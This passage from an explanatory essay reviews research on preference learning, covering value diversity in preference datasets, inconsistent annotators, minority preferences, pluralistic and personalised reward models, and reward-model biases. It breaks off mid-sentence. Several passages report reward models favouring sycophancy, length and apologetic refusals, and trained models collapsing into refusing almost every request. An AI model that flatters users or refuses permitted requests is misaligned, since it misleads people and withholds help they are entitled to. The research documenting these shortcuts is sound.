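In a preliminary study, about 200 people in each of five countries judged answers to everyday prompts and wrote some of their own. People were most divided on two of the four value dimensions the researchers considered: traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values, the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map. The main survey had 3,000 participants in each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and chose one of four answers. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer.

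Zhang and colleagues gave each choice a score of 1 if it was secular-rational (or self-expressive), 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional (or survival-oriented), then averaged each person's scores. Scores varied widely within each country, and the spread was similar across countries. They suspect this is because their prompts were about everyday matters, while the World Values Survey asks about topics like God and abortion. If they are right, a user's country is a poor predictor of which of these answers the user wants.

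Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or more self-expressive than the balanced answer. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expressive side. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

The study is best known for finding that the models' answers match only 41% of human preferences. To calculate this figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than all 21 models.

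This figure probably overstates the gap. GPT-4o had to choose one side unless its judgments in the two possible orders balanced exactly, so an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one counted as fully secular. The main analysis also left out every case where people chose the default answer, which they did between 35% of the time (in India) and 61% (in the United States). Including those cases shifted people's scores towards self-expression, though the scores stayed evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational.

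Differences between the answers that people compare matter more for a preference dataset. As mentioned earlier, only 15% of sets of four independently sampled answers included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. If each answer has the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%, and each set would need about 23 answers for 60% of sets to include a traditional one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

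Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking one model for all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model conditions each answer on the earlier ones, so a traditional answer makes another traditional one less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither value.

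The precision formula can be used to estimate the benefit. If each of these sets contains exactly one traditional answer, three of the six possible pairs in the set include it, so the share of differing pairs rises from 7.5% to 30%. Finding 400 differing pairs would then take about 1,300 pairs in total instead of 5,300.

### What the training methods learned

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether language models could learn a preference for each of the four values from data of each kind. They took the opening prompts from PRISM's conversations and used three sets of answers: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and diverse sets from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o played the part of a person who always prefers the answer closest to one value, such as tradition. The researchers then tried four methods:

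- Prompt steering puts ten of the chosen answers in the model's prompt as examples.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make chosen answers more likely than rejected ones, without a separate reward model.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. Here, the model wrote new answers and GPT-4o rewarded those that expressed the value more than an answer from the dataset.

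The table shows how often the trained Llama 3.3 70B expressed the value more strongly than the original model. A result of 50% means training had no overall effect.

| Value | Method | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, diverse sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | Prompt steering | 51% | 52% | 59% |
| Traditional | Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 54% | 71% |
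| Traditional | DPO | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Traditional | GRPO | 62% | 59% | 79% |
| Survival | Prompt steering | 43% | 52% | 53% |
| Survival | Supervised fine-tuning | 52% | 60% | 78% |
| Survival | DPO | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Survival | GRPO | 57% | 62% | 88% |

The diverse sets gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons, which covered two model sizes, four methods and four values. The exception was steering a smaller Llama model towards survival values by prompting. Answers from 21 models were a poor substitute for diverse sets from a single model, because the 21 models' answers tended towards the same values.

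Zhang and colleagues say that the standard methods cannot learn these preferences from independent samples, which is slightly too strong because some results in the table reach about 60%. The benefit of diverse sets also varied. For secular-rational values, which the models already tended to express, win rates with diverse sets were only 54% to 70%.

The GRPO results need careful interpretation because the researchers often had to keep the models trained with independent samples closer to the original model, which limits how much they can improve on it. Without this restriction, those models tended to collapse into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. But the gap remained where the restriction was equally strong for both methods. For example, when the researchers trained the smaller model towards traditional values, it scored 51% with independent samples and 83% with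 diverse sets.

This test was also easy in one respect, because the simulated person applied a single value to every choice, whereas real annotators respond to many attributes at once and are less consistent. If a method can't learn such a simple preference from a set of answers, it will probably do worse with real people choosing among the same answers.

### Two dimensions and one judge

The study's negative result is stronger than its positive one, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If independent samples seldom differ even on two of the broadest dimensions of human values, they are unlikely to differ much on narrower ones. But diverse sampling's success on those two dimensions doesn't show that it works for dialect, saving face or indirect refusals, because a request for "diverse values" might not change any of these.

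Each dimension also combines several attributes. The definition of traditional values given to GPT-4o covers religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. An answer could count as traditional for any of these reasons, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that 60% of the sets include a religious answer. Religious answers could be sparse even in a dataset with many traditional ones.

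Using GPT-4o as the judge adds some error. It agreed with the researchers' labels on the survey answers 80–84% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 88–91% for survival versus self-expression. A slightly different version of the judge, used in the training experiments, scored 85.8% and 78.3% on 120 hand-labelled pairs. The coverage figures are therefore approximate, though the increase from 15% to 60% is probably too large for judging errors to explain.

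In the training experiments, the same judge, GPT-4o, chose the preferred answers and scored the results. This doesn't weaken the negative result, because the models failed to learn the judge's preferences, whatever those were. The positive result is less secure, because a model could raise its win rate partly by learning GPT-4o's errors about which answers reflect traditional values.

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons. These came from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, not from the survey participants. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators chose from the same set of answers, so researchers can see directly where they disagree.

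Diverse sampling changes which preferences a dataset can measure and may make some harder to study. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers differ more in content and values, while their style is fairly uniform, so PRISM is probably better for studying refusals. Asking for diverse values may also produce answers that bring up a value where it doesn't belong. This could partly explain why answers about sustainability did so badly in Community Alignment.

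### Faint, inconsistent and absent preferences

Some people slightly prefer answers that save face and others have never thought about it, but annotation tools usually require both groups to choose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether recorded choices reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They borrow from survey research, which has dealt with this problem since the 1960s. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers on some issues when asked the same political questions months apart.

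Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference but has to answer. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can reverse it. A measurement artifact comes from misreading the task or not paying attention. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings.

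A person can choose inconsistently and still have a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who picks one kind of answer 75% of the time has a score difference of 1.1 in its favour. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on a weak preference like this. They worry more about choices that reflect no preference and choices that depend on wording or order.

One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine but unsettled. I would not put much weight on these proportions, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. One of their criteria for a non-attitude was also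 that they couldn't imagine a preference about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that category. In addition, PRISM's participants often rated several answers side by side, so the same greeting might deserve a lower rating next to a better one.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum score of 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

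In simulated panels of five annotators, filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The panels were small because developers often have only a few ratings per item. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise around a shared opinion.

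Treating the 18.6% as a measure of absent preferences is problematic. In the detailed results, the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. These flips show that each half disagrees with the full group on some prompts, but they don't establish which of them is right.

The other problem is that filtering out "inconsistent" raters could remove careful judgments along with careless ones. The researchers measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. They did not ask anyone the same question twice for this analysis. Someone who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others are dangerous would therefore count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's still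 an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

Showing people the same pair twice is a bad way to tell a faint preference from no preference. A person who picks one answer with probability p, independently each time, makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table compares four imaginary populations choosing between two texts that differ in one attribute.

| Population | Win rate | Same choice when the pair is repeated |
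| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone has the same faint preference | 55% | 50.5% |
| 55% always pick one text and 45% always pick the other | 55% | 100% |
| Half always pick one text and half always pick the other | 50% | 100% |

Repeating pairs easily distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one, which the win rate can't do. But distinguishing 50.5% agreement from 50% by two standard errors would take about 40,000 repeated pairs, while 400 ordinary differing pairs can distinguish a win rate of 55% from 50%. Researchers therefore need many differing pairs to detect a weak shared preference, and some repeated pairs to detect strong preferences that cancel out.

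Enough data can show that an attribute's average weight is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. With 10,000 pairs that differ on the attribute, the weight's standard error is 0.02, so an estimate of zero would rule out an average win rate above about 51% or below 49% with reasonable confidence. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that answers framed as depending on the user's preferences and circumstances won only 1 percentage point more often. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the feature was active in 12% of pairs. People may be indifferent to such framing, or some may like it as much as others dislike it.

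Other checks can show where a choice came from. If someone's choice changes when the two answers swap places, it probably depended on position. Rewording the question tests for constructed preferences, and a "no preference" button lets people without an opinion say so. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate a person's consistency. With binary choices, however, 20 repeats give a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to spot people who answer at random on easy items, but not to learn much about anyone's view of a single attribute.

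None of these checks can detect differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators to find out how they understand the question.

Random choices also make real preferences harder to detect. Suppose that people who care about an attribute pick the text with more of it 55% of the time, but half of all choices are coin flips by people with no opinion. The overall win rate drops to 52.5%, the attribute's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the number of differing pairs needed rises from 400 to 1,600. If researchers could remove the coin flips, 800 pairs would be enough, since 400 would remain. This makes filtering attractive, but only if it doesn't also remove people with unusual or finely balanced views.

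### Few people who care

In pooled data, a strong preference held by a few people can look like a weak preference held by everyone. Suppose that one person in twenty has a weight of 1.0 on appeals to faith and the rest have no preference. Those people pick the religious answer 73% of the time, but its overall win rate is 51.2%. The pooled weight is about 0.046, which takes roughly 7,500 differing pairs to detect. If researchers know who these people are, they can detect the preference with 20 differing pairs from them, about as many as a random sample of 400 differing pairs would contain.

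In this example the other 95% are indifferent. If they instead prefer the opposite, the pooled weight can be large and have the wrong sign for the minority, however much data there is. This applies to the estimated 18% of Community Alignment's annotators who prefer paragraphs to lists.

The causes also combine. PRISM has 31 Muslim participants, who would supply about 590 pairs at the median of 19 comparisons each. An attribute that differs in 4% of those pairs would have only 24 differing pairs and a standard error of about 0.4, so even a win rate of 65% would probably go undetected. PRISM as a whole has about 1,090 differing pairs for the same attribute, which is enough to detect a win rate of 53%.

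## Attributes that matter to few people

A minority's strong preference, which already looks weak in pooled data when everyone else is indifferent, can disappear completely if everyone else has a mild preference in the opposite direction. Suppose 10% of people have a weight of 1 on appeals to faith and the other 90% have a weight of −0.1. If two texts differ by one unit on this attribute, the chance that the more religious one wins is

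0.1 × σ(1) + 0.9 × σ(−0.1) = 0.1 × 0.731 + 0.9 × 0.475 = 0.501.

A single preference model fitted to these choices learns a weight of about 0.0025, and distinguishing that weight from zero would take roughly 2.5 million differing pairs. In practice the attribute has almost no effect on the model's predictions, although one person in ten picks the religious text nearly three times out of four. If researchers knew who belonged to which group, 20 differing pairs from the minority and 1,600 from the majority would be enough to detect both preferences.

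A stronger minority preference barely helps, because a person can at most pick the same text every time. If the other 90% were nearly indifferent, with a weight of −0.23 (picking the religious text 44% of the time), that text would still lose overall even if the 10% always chose it.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave a general account of this problem. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the preference model, such as who made the choice or which instructions they were following. They proved that a standard preference model, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, ranks texts by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule:

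Borda count of A = the average, over all other texts B, of the share of choices in which A beats B.

The Borda count depends on how often a text wins comparisons, not on how much anyone gains from it. "Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information lowers an answer's value by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average student gains 1.2 points, but the answer loses 80% of comparisons with an otherwise equal one, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

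Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Their proof assumes that people always choose the answer that benefits them more. The Bradley-Terry formula instead assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less, so their consistency gives some information about how strongly they feel. A model can use that information most easily if the data record which choices came from the same person.

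Pooling is usually harmless if disagreement affects every text in the same way, because the model's ranking then usually matches the average benefit. This is unlikely for social attributes, since an appeal to faith divides readers more than a soup recipe does. Giving strong preferences more influence isn't always good, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

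Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each text a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, each text has a mean μ and a spread s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A text that some people love and others hate will sometimes beat much better texts and lose to much worse ones, and the model can explain this pattern only with a large spread. The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The texts themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness choices, 77% with only the harmlessness choices, and 53% with both. So the method detected that the data mixed two standards. But each standard supplied half of the data, and a 10% minority would presumably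 be harder to detect. A large spread also doesn't show who disagrees with whom.

Later work has tried to do more than detect disagreement. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats conflicting groups' preferences as separate objectives and looks for language models that can't be improved for one group without getting worse for another. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for comparing three answers at a time instead of two. A ranking of three answers records several choices by the same person, which can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

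### One reward model per group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how poorly a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with conflicting preferences and varied the ratio between the groups. The table shows the reward model's agreement rate, which is the share of a group's choices it predicted correctly. The last column is an average weighted by group size.

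| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. Its weighted average accuracy is still slightly higher than with equal groups, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem.

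Their remedy has three steps:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that annotator's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators, then repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Train the language model. At each step, find the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, and update the language model to raise that score.

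The method is named after its third step, which maximises the minimum score across groups. It also penalises moving too far from the original language model.

With 60 simulated annotators, split evenly between two groups, the method assigned everyone to the correct group within four rounds. For one pair of groups, the resulting language model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time when judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0% by the second's. A language model trained with a single reward model on data split 10:1 between the groups won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively. This comparison overstates MaxMin's advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe training it only on evenly split data. With an even split, the single reward model gave 56.0% and 52.0%, so the second group's gain is closer to 8 points than 15. The test also used only 50 prompts.

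The meaning of "worst-off" is also unclear. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes none of the predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest average. To compare groups, developers need a common zero point, such as the score each group's model gives to the original language model's answers. The choice of zero point can affect which group gets priority.

### Sharing features between groups

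A separate reward model for a minority keeps the majority's choices from outweighing the minority's, but it has only the minority's choices to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the MaxMin experiments with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin served both groups almost equally well.

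Their alternative, published in September 2025, is a version of the additive model in which each attribute is a learned feature that combines the numbers in a language model's internal state. Everyone's choices help to determine the features, and only the weights are specific to a group. This can greatly reduce the data needed from a minority. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, has an internal state of 768 numbers, so a separate reward model built on it has to fit 768 weights from the minority's choices. A model with two shared features has to fit only two weights from those choices. The language model is then trained to raise the worst-off group's score, as in MaxMin.

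Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews, which GPT-2 continued from their first few words. The simulated majority scored reviews only on conciseness, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% conciseness. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, its average score was 0.687 with SharedRep, 16.5% higher than the 0.590 with MaxMin. A language model trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.808.

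These conditions are favourable because a formula generated all the choices consistently and the researchers told the model which group each choice came from. With real people, developers would often have to infer the groups, which is hard when one group supplies 1% of the data.

Sharing can also lower the majority's scores. In a test on chatbot conversations, the majority cared about helpfulness and harmlessness, while the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329.

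### When only the minority cares

Sharing features learned from everyone works only if those features include what the minority cares about. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 1% of them from a minority, and 4% of pairs differ in appeals to faith. If everyone responds to such appeals, even in opposite directions, about 400 pairs help the model learn the feature. If only the minority responds to them, only about four pairs help. The majority's choices on the other 396 show that the majority is indifferent, but they do not help the model recognise what the minority likes.

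The number of features matters too. Training selects the features that best predict all the choices together, so it is likely to favor a feature that slightly improves predictions for 99% of the data over one that improves them for only the other 1%. Mukherjee and colleagues also rule out negative weights, so a group that dislikes what the majority likes needs its own feature.

The film review experiment can test the condition, because both groups liked conciseness and only the minority cared about positive sentiment. The majority's score is based only on conciseness, so subtracting 30% of it from the minority's score and dividing by 0.7 gives the average sentiment of the reviews, shown in the last column below.

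| Minority's share of data | Method | Minority's score | Conciseness | Positive sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | MaxMin | 0.590 | 0.445 | 0.65 |
| 1% | SharedRep | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.68 |
| 10% | MaxMin | 0.647 | 0.592 | 0.67 |
| 10% | SharedRep | 0.706 | 0.767 | 0.68 |
| 20% | MaxMin | 0.673 | 0.523 | 0.74 |
| 20% | SharedRep | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.71 |
| Any | True scores | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.79 |

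With a 1% minority, about three quarters of SharedRep's advantage comes from conciseness, which the majority also wanted. Sentiment improves only from 0.65 to 0.68. With a 20% minority, SharedRep does slightly worse than MaxMin on sentiment, and its whole advantage comes from conciseness. The headline gain of 16.5% is therefore mostly evidence that pooling data helps with attributes everyone likes.

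Another experiment used school maths problems. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to detailed, question-led explanation. When the minority supplied 5% of the data, SharedRep did much better for it than MaxMin (0.288 against 0.137), but MaxMin was ahead at 15% and 20%. SharedRep's score for the minority fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share rose from 1% to 20%, though more data should have helped. This would be consistent with the shared features capturing little of what the minority wanted, but the researchers don't report correctness separately, so it's hard to be sure.

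Their theory is more optimistic than these results. It bounds the error in each group's scores, and the bound shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever group supplied the data. The bound can't hold for a group that supplied no data, since nothing would determine that group's weights, so I would not rely on it for very small groups.

Real social attributes would probably be even harder to learn, because few pairs of answers differ in appeals to faith or deference to elders, while almost any two film reviews differ in how positive they are. None of these experiments used a real minority group or such an attribute.

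Developers can get around the problem by naming the attribute. If they train a predictor for it on rewritten texts, as PrefPalette does, the minority's choices have to determine only one weight. But the developers must know which attribute to name, and someone still has to collect choices between texts that differ in that attribute from the people who care about it.

### Inferring a person's weights from a few choices

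Someone can belong to the majority on one attribute and a minority on another. If five unrelated attributes each had a 10% minority, 41% of people would be in at least one minority. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on averages fails such people on every attribute where they differ from the majority. Gârbacea also argues that personalisation can serve them better without making answers worse for anyone else, which a single model for everyone often can't do.

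Personalised reward models try to do this without group labels. Barreto and colleagues freeze their learned features after training and fit only the weights for each new user, a problem small enough to solve with a few of that user's choices.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts the weights further. Its model learns a small number of typical users, called prototypes, and describes each real user as a mixture of them, such as 30% of one and 70% of another. PAL was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with a majority of users who preferred longer summaries and a minority who preferred shorter ones. Given ten choices from a new user, the best version correctly predicted 91.6% of that user's other choices, compared with about 55% for methods that had not adapted to new users.

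This was an easy test, because length decided every choice and there were only two kinds of user. Both kinds cared about length, though in opposite directions, so the majority's data helped the model learn the attribute. Results on real people appear weaker. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, did not improve predictions on PRISM by using personal weights.

Variational preference learning, introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), replaces the weights with a more flexible description of the user. An encoder network takes some of a person's choices and outputs a short list of numbers, z, with a measure of how uncertain they are. The reward model then scores each text using both the text and z. The method can use the uncertainty to choose the most informative questions for a new user, so it needs fewer of them. However,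 choices reveal only differences between scores, so different users' scores can end up on very different scales, which makes it harder to train one language model on all of them.

The method can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when preference data are sparse and the reward model is very flexible, the model may make no use of z and give everyone the same scores. Training penalises the encoder for putting information into z, to stop it from memorising people's choices. If that information improves predictions only slightly, leaving z empty gives a lower loss. An attribute that matters to few people is likely to be lost this way, since it improves few predictions. To prevent this, Kim and Kim create an imaginary opposite for each annotator, who makes the reverse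 choice on every pair, and use the contrast between the two to guide the encoder. They report less of this collapse and better predictions.

All these methods depend on who supplied the training data. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. Leaving out smaller terms, the gap is proportional to

√((variation within people / n + variation between people) / m),

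where m is the number of people and n is the number of choices each one makes. More choices per person shrink only the first term, so some error remains even if n is infinite. More people shrink both. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is therefore lowest when every choice comes from a different person.

A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population. If the group is missing, collecting more choices from the people in the sample won't reveal its preferences. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten members of the group. But the bound is a poor guide to how many choices to collect from each person, because a model can infer almost nothing about a person's individual weights from one choice.

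### Normalising rewards within groups

Even with an accurate reward for each group, training the language model can favour the majority. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, address this stage. Their starting point is GRPO, which has a language model write several answers to a prompt and judges each one against the rest:

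advantage = (reward − mean reward of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Personalised GRPO, from March 2026, calculates the advantage using a running mean and standard deviation for the user's preference group rather than those of the batch.

Suppose answers for a minority group have averaged 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model writes a batch of answers that all score 0.4. Ordinary GRPO gives them an advantage of zero because their scores are equal, so the model learns nothing from them. Personalised GRPO gives them +1. A single running average for all users could be worse than either. If it stood at 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.18, these answers would get −1.9, and training would make the model less likely to produce them even though they are unusually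 good for the minority.

In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues used film-viewing records and grouped users by age, gender and occupation. The language model had to pick from a short list the film that a user watched next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalised by group within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
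| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalised GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Personalised GRPO was the most accurate, but it narrowed the gap between groups by only about 1 point. Variational preference learning was almost as accurate on average, but its gap was nearly double that of ordinary GRPO, so personalisation doesn't automatically help the people a model serves worst. The group labels also have to be informative, because assigning users to groups at random removed the benefit.

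The test involved no social or cultural attributes and no learned preference model, since the reward depended mainly on whether the model picked the right film. The reward model for a minority with few recorded choices may itself be wrong, in which case normalising the rewards would only make the language model better at learning the wrong preferences.

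## What a model falls back on when the signal is weak

A preference model scores every text, including texts that differ on an attribute its training data barely cover. The weight it gives that attribute can come from the language model it was built on, or from easier-to-learn attributes that happened to match people's choices.

### The language model underneath

The language model that developers start from (the base model) influences what a reward model's added layer learns. Suppose training changes only the added layer, which computes the score w · h from the base model's internal state h, and w starts at zero. Each training step adds a multiple of the chosen answer's state minus the rejected answer's, so after training on n pairs

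w = c_1 × (h_chosen,1 − h_rejected,1) + … + c_n × (h_chosen,n − h_rejected,n),

where every c is positive. A new text therefore scores well if its internal state resembles those of chosen answers more than those of rejected ones. The base model determines which texts resemble each other.

Suppose every training pair differs only in politeness, and the reward model learns a weight of 1 on politeness. In one base model, the direction for deference to elders overlaps slightly with the direction for politeness (an inner product of 0.3). In another, it points slightly the other way (−0.2). The reward model built on the first then has a weight of 0.3 on deference, and the one built on the second has a weight of −0.2, although no training pair differed in deference. If two answers are one unit apart on deference, the first reward model predicts that 57% of people will pick the more deferential answer,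 and the second predicts 45%.

This is a simplification, because training usually changes the base model as well, but real reward models do differ in this way. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers used 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. Each reward model scored every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer. The researchers then checked the rankings of words from a psychologists' list covering agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

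Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized and only relative, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in those ten, and Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

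A second word list, based on moral foundations theory, gave less clear results. When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family also ranked the words higher when the question was about the worst thing. This could mean that one family gives those words higher scores whatever the question.

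The difference in agency and communion was already present in the base models, before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. To see how long it lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings for each. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. They also trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, and concluded that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, although that team's training method deliberately preserved some of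 the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

If two reward models trained on the same choices disagree about agency, at least one of them must be wrong about the people who made those choices. The study can't show which, because it has no human rankings for comparison. It also relies on one-word answers, and a reward model might score a paragraph of career advice differently. The 100,000 figure counts all pairs, and the researchers don't report how many of them differed in agency or communion. An attribute that comes up less often would presumably need more pairs in total. PRISM, with about 27,000 pairs, is well below the threshold even for these two broad values.

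### Easier attributes that agree with people's choices

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the recorded choices without being the reason for them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that a standard reward model's scores correlated strongly with answer length and less strongly with tone and sycophancy. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a widely used test for reward models. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals always predicted the label correctly. Length doubled the odds in a subset designed to have neutral labels. For questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features predicted the label.

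Reward models can also exaggerate a weak pattern in their data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to increase one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They compared four reward models with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with people 39% of the time. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices but at +0.36 with the scores of a strong reward model. In the data used to train these models, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54% of the time when only one answer contained it, which corresponds to a weight of only about 0.18. Yet on the jargon pairs, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. One plausible reason is that jargon in the original answers often came with real expertise, while the jargon in the rewrites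 added none.

Shortcuts also tend to be learned first. At the start of training all scores are equal, and an attribute's weight grows at a rate proportional to

share of pairs that differ × typical size of the difference × (win rate − loss rate).

Suppose every pair of answers differs in length by one unit and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. The weight on length then grows at a rate of 1 × 1 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20. If only 4% of pairs differ in deference, also by one unit, and the more deferential answer wins 73% of the time, the weight on deference grows at a rate of 0.04 × 1 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.018. The weight on length grows about eleven times as fast, although people respond much more strongly to deference when answers differ in it.

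*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves something similar for a simplified neural network. If a shortcut is frequent and strong enough, the network learns it faster than the real cause early in training. In a simple additive model, this order doesn't matter if training runs long enough, because the weights reach the same final values. But developers often train reward models for only one or two passes through the data, so a slow-growing weight may never reach its final value.

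Attributes also differ in how complicated they are to recognise. Length requires only counting, while deference can depend on who is speaking to whom. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the data as briefly as possible. The total to minimise is

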